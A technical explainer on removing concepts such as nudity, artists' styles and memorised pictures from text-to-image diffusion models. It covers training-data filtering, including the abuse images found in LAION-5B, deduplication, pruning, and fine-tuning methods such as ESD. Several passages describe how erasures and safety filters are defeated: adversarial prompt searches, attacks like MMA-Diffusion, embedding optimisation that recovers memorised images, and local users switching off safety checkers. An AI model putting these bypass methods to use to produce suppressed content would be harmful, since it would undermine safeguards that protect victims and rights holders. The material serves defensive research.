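# Removing styles, identities and unsafe content from image generators

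## How image generators work and what removing a concept means

Text-to-image generators turn a written description into a picture. Developers train them on captioned images from the web, far too many for anyone to check one by one. The generators therefore learn to do things their developers may not want, such as depicting nudity, imitating living artists, showing real people and sometimes reproducing a training picture almost exactly. Concept erasure means changing a trained generator, or how people run it, so that it no longer depicts a chosen concept, called the target concept, but keeps its other abilities. Many methods also need an anchor concept, which the generator draws instead. If the target is "painting by Van Gogh", the anchor might be "painting" or an empty prompt. The generator is called the original model before the change and the erased model afterwards.

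People generate large amounts of the material that developers try to prevent. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) cites a count by Wagner and Cetinić of 40.6 million images on Civitai, a website where people share image models and the pictures they make with them. The share flagged as not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Civitai is only one website with its own audience, but it is also a main source of the models that people download and run at home.

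### One picture, step by step

Most research on erasure has used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model with open weights, so anyone can download, run and retrain it. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still used it for testing. Suppose a user types "a photo of an astronaut riding a horse on mars".

A text encoder first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Together these lists form the text embedding. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which also covers version 1.4, the encoder is CLIP, a ready-made network that stayed fixed while the rest of the model trained.

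The program then fills a small grid with random noise. This grid, called the latent, is a compressed representation of the picture. Its sides are one-eighth as long as the picture's and each cell holds 4 numbers, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels needs 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this arrangement to save computing power. One network handles the fine detail that the eye hardly notices, and the network that needs more computation works only on what the picture contains.

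The network that takes so much computation is the U-Net. It takes in the noisy grid, the number of the current step and the text embedding, and outputs a noise prediction, which is its estimate of the noise in the grid. The program removes part of that noise and runs the U-Net again on the result, typically 50 times. In *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a university teaching notebook, the whole loop is a few lines of code that predict the noise, adjust the prediction and take a step. The loop includes no check on what the picture will show. When it finishes, a decoder expands the grid into the picture.

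The words act on the picture through the U-Net's cross-attention layers. Each layer computes a query for every position in the grid, and a key and a value for every token of the prompt:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,\tau(y),\quad V=W_V\,\tau(y)$$

Here φ(z_t) is the U-Net's current description of the grid, τ(y) is the text embedding of prompt y, and d is the length of a key. The layer multiplies a position's query with every key to get one score per token. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted average of the values. A patch where the horse is forming can thus get most of its information from the token "horse". Since only the matrices W_K and W_V act directly on the text embedding, many erasure methods modify them to break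 the link between a word and its appearance. Xiang and colleagues argue that breaking this link often leaves the model still able to draw the thing.

### What the training teaches

The U-Net learns from damaged pictures. For each captioned training picture, the training program computes the latent z, picks a random step t, mixes in random noise ε to get z_t = α_t z + σ_t ε (the two factors set how much picture and how much noise remain), and measures how far the network's noise prediction ε_θ is from the noise that went in:

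$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The expression is the squared error, averaged over pictures, captions, steps and noise. Training lowers this error by making small adjustments to the weights θ. No term in the expression refers to a particular concept, and no weight in the trained network has a label such as "nudity". A developer therefore can't remove a concept by finding its entry and deleting it.

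One further device matters for nearly everything that follows. A network that trains only on this loss follows prompts rather loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, fixed this by training a single network both with and without prompts. CompVis did the same for version 1.4 by leaving out the caption 10% of the time. At each step of generation the program then makes two noise predictions, one with the prompt c and one with an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerates the difference between them:

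$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+s\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr)$$

Suppose a prediction consisted of only two numbers. Without the prompt it is (1, 0), with the prompt it is (1, 2), and the guidance scale s is 7.5, the usual setting for Stable Diffusion. The difference is (0, 2), and multiplying it by 7.5 gives (0, 15). Adding this to the prediction without the prompt gives (1, 15). The first number stays at 1 because the prompt didn't affect it, while the second rises to 15, far above the 0 and 2 that the network predicted.

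At a scale of 0 the prompt has no effect, and at 1 the program uses the prompted prediction unchanged. Above 1 it also pushes away from the unprompted prediction, which ties the image more closely to the prompt but makes the results less varied, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains. (Ho and Salimans write the formula with a weight w, where s = 1 + w, so a scale of 7.5 is a w of 6.5 in their notation.) The formula is useful for removal because the difference between the two predictions acts as a direction toward the concept. With a scale of −1 the example gives (1, −2), a step away from whatever the prompt describes, and several erasure methods use this reversal.

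Newer generators replace the U-Net with a transformer, and those that use flow matching predict the direction from noise to image instead of the noise itself. All of these generators still build a picture through repeated small updates.

### Changing a model after training

Fine-tuning is further training that starts from a model's finished weights, usually with far less data than the original training. People use it to teach a model new things, and erasure methods use it to remove concepts the model has already learned.

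Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for language models. The method leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W₀ + BA. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix contains one million numbers, but a LoRA of rank 4 needs only 8,000. For the language model GPT-3, LoRA shrank the file stored for each adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Users can share such a file, add it to a model and remove it again. If a developer delivers an erasure as a separate LoRA file, anyone who has the original weights can therefore leave the file out.

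Personalisation teaches a model one subject. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned a generator on three to five photographs of a subject such as somebody's dog, with the caption "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token with little meaning of its own. Afterwards, prompts containing the token produced images of that dog in any scene. To stop the model from drawing every dog as this one, *DreamBooth* also trained it on about a thousand dog pictures that it had generated before fine-tuning. Training took about five minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The same method works for a person's face or an artist's drawings.

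Textual inversion, which Gal and colleagues published at about the same time, changes no weights. It searches for a new text embedding, effectively a made-up word, that leads the frozen model to produce the subject. When Ruiz and colleagues had people compare the two methods on Stable Diffusion, 68% of answers found DreamBooth more faithful to the subject and 22% textual inversion. They attributed the difference to the fact that an embedding cannot extend what the frozen model is able to produce. This limitation makes textual inversion useful for testing erasure. If a learned embedding brings back a removed style, the erased model could probably still draw it, because the embedding is unlikely to have supplied the style itself.

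### Four places to intervene

A developer can act at four points on the way from training data to picture.

- Training data: leave out pictures of the target before training begins.
- Weights: change the trained network, by fine-tuning or by computing new attention matrices directly.
- Generation process: keep the weights and alter what happens while the program runs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists three ways: changing the guidance formula, changing the text embedding, and screening or rewriting the prompt.
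- Finished image: run a detector on the result and withhold it if the target appears. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came with a safety checker of this sort, which replaces explicit images with black ones.

*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) divides the field in the same way. Other papers divide it differently. For example, *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) groups changes to guidance and checks on the finished image as "post-hoc correction", although the two fail in different ways.

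Cleaning the data seems the most thorough of these options, since a model cannot copy a picture that was never in its training set, but developers usually discover the problem after training and then have to start again. CompVis reports that the first Stable Diffusion series took 150,000 processor-hours on 256 A100s, or more than three weeks with every processor busy. No developer can repeat that each time an artist objects, and most people who build products on an open-weight model have neither the hardware nor the original data. Retraining also might not work. Xiang and colleagues point out that exhaustive filtering of web-scale data remains difficult, and Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, add that generators combine concepts they have learned: a model trained on harmless pictures of children and harmless pictures of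 beer can draw a child drinking beer. Retraining from scratch still makes sense when a developer is about to train a new model anyway. For a model already in use, the practical options are the other three places.

### Suppression and preservation

An erasure has to achieve two things. Suppression means that the erased model no longer produces the target concept. Preservation means that it produces everything else as well as before. Either is trivial alone, because a model that returns grey squares suppresses perfectly and an untouched model preserves perfectly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, write the pair as one objective that covers many fine-tuning methods:

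$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t\,|\,c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t\,|\,\tilde c)\right\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t\,|\,c_r)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t\,|\,c_r)\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here θ₀ denotes the original model's weights and θ the weights being trained. The first term moves the model's prediction for the target prompt c_e towards the original model's prediction for the anchor c̃. The second term keeps predictions for unrelated prompts c_r close to those of the original model, and λ controls the strength of this second term.

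Measurements by Mansi and colleagues on the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggest that removing a concept more thoroughly can make a model's other pictures worse, but does not always do so. They ran a nudity detector on pictures generated from I2P, a standard set of prompts that tend to yield inappropriate pictures. The detector found nudity for 17.9% of the prompts with the original model. ESD, an early fine-tuning method, reduced this only to 14.0%, and changed the FID, a distance between generated and real pictures for which lower is better, by 1.5. SalUn, which retrains only the weights that seem most involved in the concept, reduced it to 2.0% but changed the FID by 27.3. MACE reduced it to 2.3% with almost no change in FID, though its pictures matched their prompts somewhat less well than the original model's.

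How much suppression is enough depends on the target and, even more, on who is using the model. An occasional sky in Van Gogh's style is a nuisance, but a developer has a legal duty to prevent some images.

### Four kinds of user

The *ordinary user* types plain prompts. They may ask for the target by name, or a harmless prompt may produce it unasked. Intervening at any of the four places can work here, and a simple test with a list of prompts measures the result fairly well.

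The *prompt searcher* tries to generate the target concept by testing unusual wordings until one works, or by supplying an image for the generator to start from. *SafeRedir* (2026) describes the typical situation as a hosted service, where the attacker can send any prompt but cannot look inside the model, and the company controls the weights and the surrounding system. Attackers can partly make up for this lack of access by preparing prompts on a substitute model and then using them on the hosted one. Mansi and colleagues list attacks of this kind, including MMA-Diffusion, which alters the prompt and an input image together to get past filters.

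The *local user* has downloaded the weights and runs the model on their own machine. This user can switch off prompt filters, altered guidance and safety checkers, so Zheng and colleagues count only changes to the training data or the weights as defences for open-weight models. The local user can also search for prompts far more efficiently than someone without the weights, by using them to calculate which changes of wording bring the output closer to the target. In the *AEGIS* experiments, a Stable Diffusion 1.4 model treated with ESD to remove nudity still produced it for 20% of the test prompts as written and for 76% after an attack of this type had adjusted them, so testing only the unmodified prompts would have missed most of the failures.

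The *retrainer* changes the weights again, and may not intend any harm. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, note that people routinely adapt open-weight models with DreamBooth, LoRA and similar methods, and that this can weaken or undo an erasure. They want persistence, meaning suppression that survives later fine-tuning on unrelated subjects, to count as a third goal beside the other two. Zheng and colleagues exclude the retrainer from their threat model because retraining can in principle bring back any concept. They are right that it can, since DreamBooth can teach a model a dog that was not in its training data, and can therefore teach an erased model a face or a style, however complete the erasure was. So if a concept returns after someone trains the model on pictures of it, that is weak evidence against the erasure method. The evidence is stronger if the concept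 returns after training on something else, or after much less training than a model without any trace of it would need.

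## Cleaning the training data: abusive images and duplicates

Before training a new generator, a developer can choose which pictures it learns from. The usual tool for sorting them is a classifier, a network that is trained on hand-labelled examples and then gives each picture a score. Stable Diffusion's training data came from LAION, a non-profit organisation that also built a classifier for sexual content. The classifier's score, p_unsafe, runs from 0 (almost certainly harmless) to 1 (almost certainly explicit). The developer sets a threshold and drops every picture that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more unwanted pictures but also discards more harmless ones.

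### Filtering a billion images

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, compared more than 20 ways of finding pictures of children in captioned training data. They looked for all pictures of children because child-safety groups recommend keeping children out of any training set that contains adult sexual content, in case the generator combines the two. The most sensitive method used both a model that answers questions about pictures and a list of 556 words and phrases for children, and it found 93.9% of the pictures of children in a labelled sample of the dataset CC3M.

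About 7.1% of the images in CC3M show a child, and the filter removed 27.2% of the whole set. At the same rates, a billion images would include about 70.8 million that show children. The filter would remove 66.5 million of these and leave 4.3 million in the training set. It would remove 272 million images in total, including about 205 million without children, or 22% of all the images without children. Part of this loss comes from the word list, which also matches parts of words, such as "brat" in "celebration".

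A less sensitive method from the same comparison found 87.9% of the children. It would leave 8.6 million of them in the billion pictures, twice as many as the more sensitive method, but would discard 38 million harmless pictures of people instead of 122 million. Labelling is also slow. Creţu and colleagues needed nine days on eight A100 GPUs to label 34 million pictures, so a billion would take the same machines about nine months.

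### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2

When OpenAI filtered the training data for DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator, it accepted losing harmless pictures in order to remove more violent and sexual ones. Its staff collected a few hundred examples and counterexamples for each category and trained classifiers on them. To reduce false alarms, people then labelled pictures that the current classifier had flagged at a deliberately low threshold. To find misses, the team trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data, noted which unwanted pictures they tended to miss, and searched the unlabelled data for similar ones. The final filter removed about 5% of the training set, and most of the removed pictures did not break OpenAI's content policy. OpenAI reasoned that a developer can always train a model on more data later, but that making it forget something is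 much harder.

The filter also changed who appeared in the pictures. OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier generator, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the training captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that web pictures show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that its classifiers might be biased too.

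To correct this, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered set, and gave each remaining picture x the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\,|\,x)}{P(\text{filtered}\,|\,x)}$$

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, the picture gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and counts four times in the training loss. With these weights, the changes for "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1%. Weighting can only increase the influence of images that passed the filter, though, and OpenAI later loosened the filter. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this gave the company more training data and reduced the bias against depicting women.

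Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, reversed course within weeks. For version 2.0, in November 2022, it dropped every picture with a p_unsafe above 0.1, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*. Fortune (2022) reported the founder Emad Mostaque's explanation to users: the company had to prevent pictures of children or pornographic pictures, because a model that allowed both was a recipe for disaster. (Users also found that artists' names no longer worked, but Mostaque attributed that to the way the new version encoded prompts.)

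Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) concedes that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. For version 2.1 the company raised the threshold to 0.98 and trained the existing model further, adding 220,000 steps for the basic version. It reported better anatomy and hands. The extra training might have improved these anyway, so this is only suggestive evidence that the strict filter had made the model worse at drawing bodies. Creţu and colleagues cite two later studies in which version 2 models still produced sexually explicit pictures despite the filtering.

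### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Classifiers are poorly suited to finding images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal and make up a tiny share of web data. Before releasing LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion links to captioned pictures and the source of Stable Diffusion's training data, LAION had filtered it to remove such images. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) showed that some remained.

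Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, mainly used hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also matches resized or compressed copies. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, so researchers can identify a picture without looking at it. The observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the team viewed no abuse content. Thiel also found unlisted images by using classifiers and searching for pictures similar to the matches.

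The team examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports that they found 3,226 suspected abuse images, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008.

LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) compared its links with Thiel's list and with more than 16 million hashes from two child-protection organisations, and removed all 2,236 matches without opening any of them. It also removed entries that scored above 0.95 on p_unsafe and had suspicious words in their text. This second step removed about 65 million entries, or 29,000 for every known match. A stricter version also leaves out entries that score above 0.45, which makes it 3% smaller than the original list.

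LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit and says it disproves estimates of many thousands, but the Stanford team called its own count "a significant undercount". LAION's limit covers only images that its partners knew about by July 2024, so the true number could well be higher.

Most of the matches scored above 0.99, so even Stable Diffusion 2.1's looser filter would have excluded them. But the data used to train the classifiers can be contaminated too. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes a check of NudeNet, a collection of 700,000 pictures that researchers use to train nudity detectors. The centre found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful pictures of minors.

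The effect of the abuse images in LAION-5B on the models is uncertain. According to the Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, the images probably had some influence, but their number does not show that it was drastic. A model can also combine what it has learned about sexual activity with what it has learned about children.

### What a filtered model can still draw

If models can combine concepts in this way, removing every abuse image would not be enough. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) demonstrated this ability on two small datasets, one of coloured digits and one of celebrity faces. The researchers left certain combinations of features out of the training data and still obtained them from the trained models. Each individual feature was in the training data, so the experiments do not show that a model can produce a feature that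 was missing from it.

Developers therefore have to remove one of the ingredients, and Creţu and colleagues tested how well that works. They trained generators with the Stable Diffusion 1 design from scratch on CC3M and on LAION-Face, a set of 34 million pictures with faces. They used each dataset both with and without the pictures their filter had flagged as showing children. Since nobody may legally produce abuse images for research, they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, and paid people to judge the pictures. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. They reported the smallest n for which this chance reaches 95%.

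With prompts the researchers wrote themselves, the filtered models needed 12 attempts on CC3M (a success rate of about 23% per picture) and 9 on LAION-Face. An automated search for better prompts reduced these numbers to 9 and 7. The one large effect of filtering was that the people in the successful pictures looked older, about 15 on average compared with 7 or 8 for the unfiltered models. The remaining ability may come from pictures of children that the filter missed, which the researchers estimate at 9,800 in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face.

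Filtering can work better when the filter misses almost nothing. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which OpenAI removed all pictures of people from the training data of a GLIDE model and then could not prompt the model to produce any, but few customers would want a generator that cannot depict people.

Images that the safety filter misses only partly explain why models produce sexual and other unsafe pictures. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained models on data in which the filter flagged nothing, and they still produced unsafe pictures. The synthetic training pictures were a possible cause, but the share of unsafe outputs rose to 23.1% when real pictures were used instead. Changing the safety filter did not remove the problem either. Replacing the text encoder with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP altered to suppress unsafe content, gave the lowest rate, 9.6%. This suggests that part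 of the problem comes from the ready-made text encoder, which learned from its own web data and is unaffected by a developer's image filter.

Further training can undo even perfect filtering. Creţu and colleagues tested this with Sprigatito, a Pokémon that appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 and so could not have been in its training data. No prompt made the model generate it. They then trained a LoRA on 200 pictures of the character, and 87 of 100 generated pictures showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. The model had learned about glasses in its original training and combined them with the new character. *No Safe Dose* reports that fine-tuning on only safe pictures raised the unsafe rate of every model tested, whether or not its original training data had been filtered.

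The harm from filtering depends on how much data is removed and how the harm is measured. *No Safe Dose* found no systematic loss of picture quality, but only 1.2% of its unfiltered data was unsafe. Creţu and colleagues removed more than a quarter of their data and still saw almost no significant change on a standard quality measure, but they found damage when they tested individual words. On LAION-Face, the filtered model had more trouble with "playground", probably because most playground pictures in a collection of faces show children. For "mother", the filtered LAION-Face and CC3M models both drew women who looked older. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these effects on LAION-Face, but on CC3M it made playgrounds harder to produce.

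### Memorised images

Abuse images that appear repeatedly in the training data carry an additional risk, because a model can learn to reproduce a particular picture and the victim in it. Researchers call memorisation "verbatim" when the copy is nearly exact and "template" when the model repeats only part of the image, such as the background. Memorised photographs of private people and copyrighted works also raise legal questions.

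Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), looked for verbatim copies in Stable Diffusion's output. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training pictures, the ones most likely to be memorised, and generated 500 images from each caption. Each image started from different noise, which normally leads to a different picture, so if many of the 500 were nearly identical, the model was probably reproducing a training picture. An automatic comparison with the training pictures confirmed 94 copies, and inspection by eye raised the total to 109, or about 3 in 10,000 of the pictures tested.

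Somepalli, Singla and colleagues found a much higher rate in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2023) because they counted looser copying. They generated images from 9,000 random training captions and compared them with 12 million training pictures using SSCD, a network that measures how similar two images are even after editing. In 1.88% of cases the similarity was above 0.5, a level that includes copied objects and backgrounds. Later studies of verbatim memorisation usually require 0.7. The 12 million pictures were only a small part of the training set, so the search could have missed copies of other training pictures.

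The training loss explains why models copy at all. Suppose a caption belongs to only one picture, whose latent is z*. For this caption, training always mixes noise into the same latent, z_t = α_t z* + σ_t ε, so one noise prediction has no error:

$$\epsilon=\frac{z_t-\alpha_t z^{*}}{\sigma_t}$$

A network that makes this prediction at every step removes exactly the noise that separates the grid from z*, so generation ends at the training picture. The loss would therefore be lowest if the network memorised every picture with its caption. But a network has too few weights to store them all, and it is trained on most of them only a few times. A picture that occurs a thousand times in the data, however, contributes a thousand times as much to the average error as one that occurs once, so learning it exactly lowers the loss far more.

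OpenAI found that duplicates in the training data led an early version of DALL-E 2 to copy pictures. Given 50,000 training prompts, the model copied a few hundred pictures, mostly simple graphics, and all of them had near-duplicates in the data. One was a clock face that appeared many times with different hours. Comparing every pair among hundreds of millions of pictures would have taken too long, so OpenAI sorted them into 1,024 clusters of similar pictures and compared only within clusters. In a trial, this found 85% of duplicate pairs, and repeating it with five different clusterings found 97%.

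The procedure removed almost a quarter of the training set, and OpenAI then found no copies among the new model's images for the same 50,000 prompts. Human judges slightly preferred the new model's images. Removing duplicates can still do harm that an overall comparison does not show. *FairDeDup* (2024) found that halving a LAION dataset this way hardly changed the accuracy of models that match images with text, but could widen the gap in how well they recognised men and women.

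Image generators can also reproduce training pictures that have no duplicates. Carlini and colleagues tested Imagen, a Google generator, on the 500 training pictures least like the others. It reproduced three, each of which occurred only once.

How long a model trains also affects whether it copies its training pictures. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues trained models on pictures of faces and found that good pictures appeared after about the same number of steps whatever the size of the training set. Copying began later, after a time that grew in proportion to the number of training pictures. A developer with a large dataset can therefore stop training before copying starts. A model probably starts copying a heavily duplicated picture much earlier than the rest, though the researchers did not test this.

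The size of the network also affects how much it memorizes. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes removing the attention heads that contribute least near the end of generation, when little noise remains, and then briefly retraining the model. With less capacity, the network should learn general patterns instead of individual pictures. The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small pictures, so its value for large generators is still unknown.

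Wen, Liu and colleagues, in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024), detected copying during generation by measuring the difference between the model's noise predictions with and without the prompt. Classifier-free guidance amplifies this same difference. It is unusually large for memorised prompts, often from the first step, so a company can stop the generation or alter the prompt, though someone running the model locally can skip the check.

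### Switching memorised images off

A more permanent remedy would be pruning, which means finding the weights that store a memorised picture and setting them to zero. *Finding NeMo* (2024) reported that individual neurons in the cross-attention layers were responsible for memorisation and that a developer could switch them off with little effect on other pictures. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace* (2024) used a pruning method called Wanda, reached a similar conclusion, and found that different groups of memorised prompts led to largely the same neurons.

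In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) tested whether the pictures were really gone. They used prompts known to produce copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted a picture as memorised if at least one of ten attempts had an SSCD similarity to it above 0.7. They then adjusted the text embedding for 50 steps, much as in textual inversion, to try to bring the picture back.

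| Treatment of the model | Copies with the original prompt | Copies with an adjusted embedding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | not reported |
| NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Wanda | 0% | 72% |

The same 50 steps of adjusting the embedding produced almost no copies of training pictures that the model had not memorised, and forcing an arbitrary picture out of the model took more than 500 steps. This suggests that the adjusted embedding was not itself supplying the memorised pictures. The pruned models still contained those pictures, and pruning had mostly stopped the captions from producing them.

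Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorisation is not confined to a few neurons. When they started from 100 random embeddings, all 100 led to the same memorised picture, yet the final embeddings were still far apart. Wanda also selected rather different weights depending on which of these embeddings it analysed. The earlier finding of shared neurons may still be right for ordinary captions, if those neurons help connect captions to stored pictures. The failure of two pruning methods also doesn't prove that no small set of weights is responsible. But heavier pruning didn't solve the problem with either method. With 10% of the weights removed instead of 1%, Wanda eliminated the copies but badly damaged the model's other pictures, and NeMo still failed.

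Retraining all the weights worked. Kowalczuk and colleagues repeatedly searched for embeddings that made the model reproduce a memorised picture, and trained it to generate similar but not identical pictures from those embeddings. They also trained on ordinary data to preserve everything else the model had learned. After five passes through the data, adjusted embeddings recovered only 2% of the memorised pictures, and the model's FID improved slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6. The same approach failed with a LoRA. ESD, the early concept-erasure method, also failed, with 98% of the pictures still recoverable.

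The fix only covers images that the developer already knows the model has memorised. Researchers have a comprehensive public list of these images for only one model, Stable Diffusion 1.4.

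## Fine-tuning a trained model to forget a concept

A developer can list the training pictures that a model copies, but nobody can list every picture that taught it nudity or a painter's style. To erase such a concept, developers fine-tune the model to respond differently to prompts that describe it. Most methods minimise a more general form of the objective given earlier:

$$L(\theta)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t\,|\,c_e)-r\right\rVert_2^2}_{\text{erasing}}+\lambda\,\underbrace{L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)}_{\text{preservation}}$$

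The erasing loss moves the noise prediction for the target prompt c_e towards a replacement r, which the developer chooses. As before, r can be the original model's prediction for an anchor concept, but there are other options. The developer also chooses which weights to train and which pictures to train them on.

### ESD: guidance in reverse

ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, gets its replacement by running classifier-free guidance backwards. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, began with the pictures that an erased model should produce. Let P₀(x) be the probability that the original model produces picture x, and P₀(c|x) the probability that this picture shows concept c. The erased model should then follow

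$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_0(x)}{P_0(c\,|\,x)^{\eta}}$$

The more clearly a picture shows the concept, the larger the denominator and the less likely the model is to generate that picture. The erasing strength η controls the size of this effect.

To get a training goal from this, take the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to the picture. Bayes' rule gives P₀(c|x) = P₀(x|c)P₀(c)/P₀(x), and P₀(c) drops out because it does not depend on the picture:

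$$\nabla\log P_\theta(x)=\nabla\log P_0(x)-\eta\,\bigl[\nabla\log P_0(x\,|\,c)-\nabla\log P_0(x)\bigr]$$

For a noisy picture, a diffusion model's noise prediction is proportional to such a gradient, with the opposite sign. Noise predictions can therefore take the place of all the gradients:

$$r=\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\bigl[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

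This is the guidance formula with a scale of −η. In the earlier example, the original model predicted (1, 0) without the prompt and (1, 2) with it. With η = 1, the replacement is (1, 0) − (0, 2) = (1, −2), and ESD trains the model to predict this whenever the prompt names the target. If the prediction without the prompt stays at (1, 0), guidance with a scale of 7.5 then amplifies the change to give (1, −15), where the original model gave (1, 15).

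ESD needs only the name of the target. For each update, the model being trained generates a partly finished picture from that name, and a frozen copy of the original model makes the two predictions that form r. Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 updates with one picture each and no preservation loss. In *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), Li, Xiong and colleagues measured 44 minutes for ESD on an A6000 workstation graphics processor. Published results for ESD are not always comparable because researchers use different settings. For example, *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses 200 updates per concept and a learning rate ten times the original.

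Gandikota and colleagues recommend training different layers for different targets. To remove a style, they train only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt affects the image (a variant called ESD-x). Users usually ask for a style by the artist's name, so changing the effect of that name is enough. To remove nudity, they train all the other layers of the U-Net (ESD-u), because these help draw things even when the prompt doesn't mention them, and many prompts that produce nudity don't mention it. When they used ESD-u to remove Van Gogh's style, images in other painters' styles also lost some of their features.

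On the 4,703 prompts of I2P, ESD-u reduced the number of pictures with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, produced 417. Mansi and colleagues measured a far smaller effect for ESD, which different variants of the method or different detector settings might explain. A developer should repeat the test on their own model before relying on either result.

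For styles, 13 people looked at five works by an artist and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made a further picture. The original model's imitations scored 3.21 on average and those of ESD-x 1.12. (Real works by the artist scored only 3.85.)

The rule about layers may be specific to ESD. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) reports that another method, SDD, reduced nudity much more than ESD-x, although both train only the cross-attention layers. SDD replaces the concept's prediction with the prediction for an empty prompt, and the paper suggests that ESD-x may be limited by its reversed guidance rather than by the choice of layers.

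### Choosing what the model draws instead

ESD pushes the model away from the target without specifying what should appear in its place. *All but One* (2023) criticises it for often mapping the target to something completely unrelated. Concept ablation avoids this by using an anchor. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trained a model to treat "Grumpy Cat", a cat famous from internet jokes, as "cat":

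$$L=\mathbb{E}\left\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t\,|\,c_e)-\text{sg}\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t\,|\,\tilde c)\bigr]\right\rVert+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t\,|\,\tilde c)\right\rVert$$

Here c̃ is the anchor prompt, and "sg" (stop gradient) means the update treats the anchor's prediction as fixed. If "cat" gives the prediction (1, 1), the goal for "Grumpy Cat" is also (1, 1). The second term is ordinary training on pictures of the anchor. It prevents the update from damaging the model's output for "cat", which is at risk because the target prompt also contains that word.

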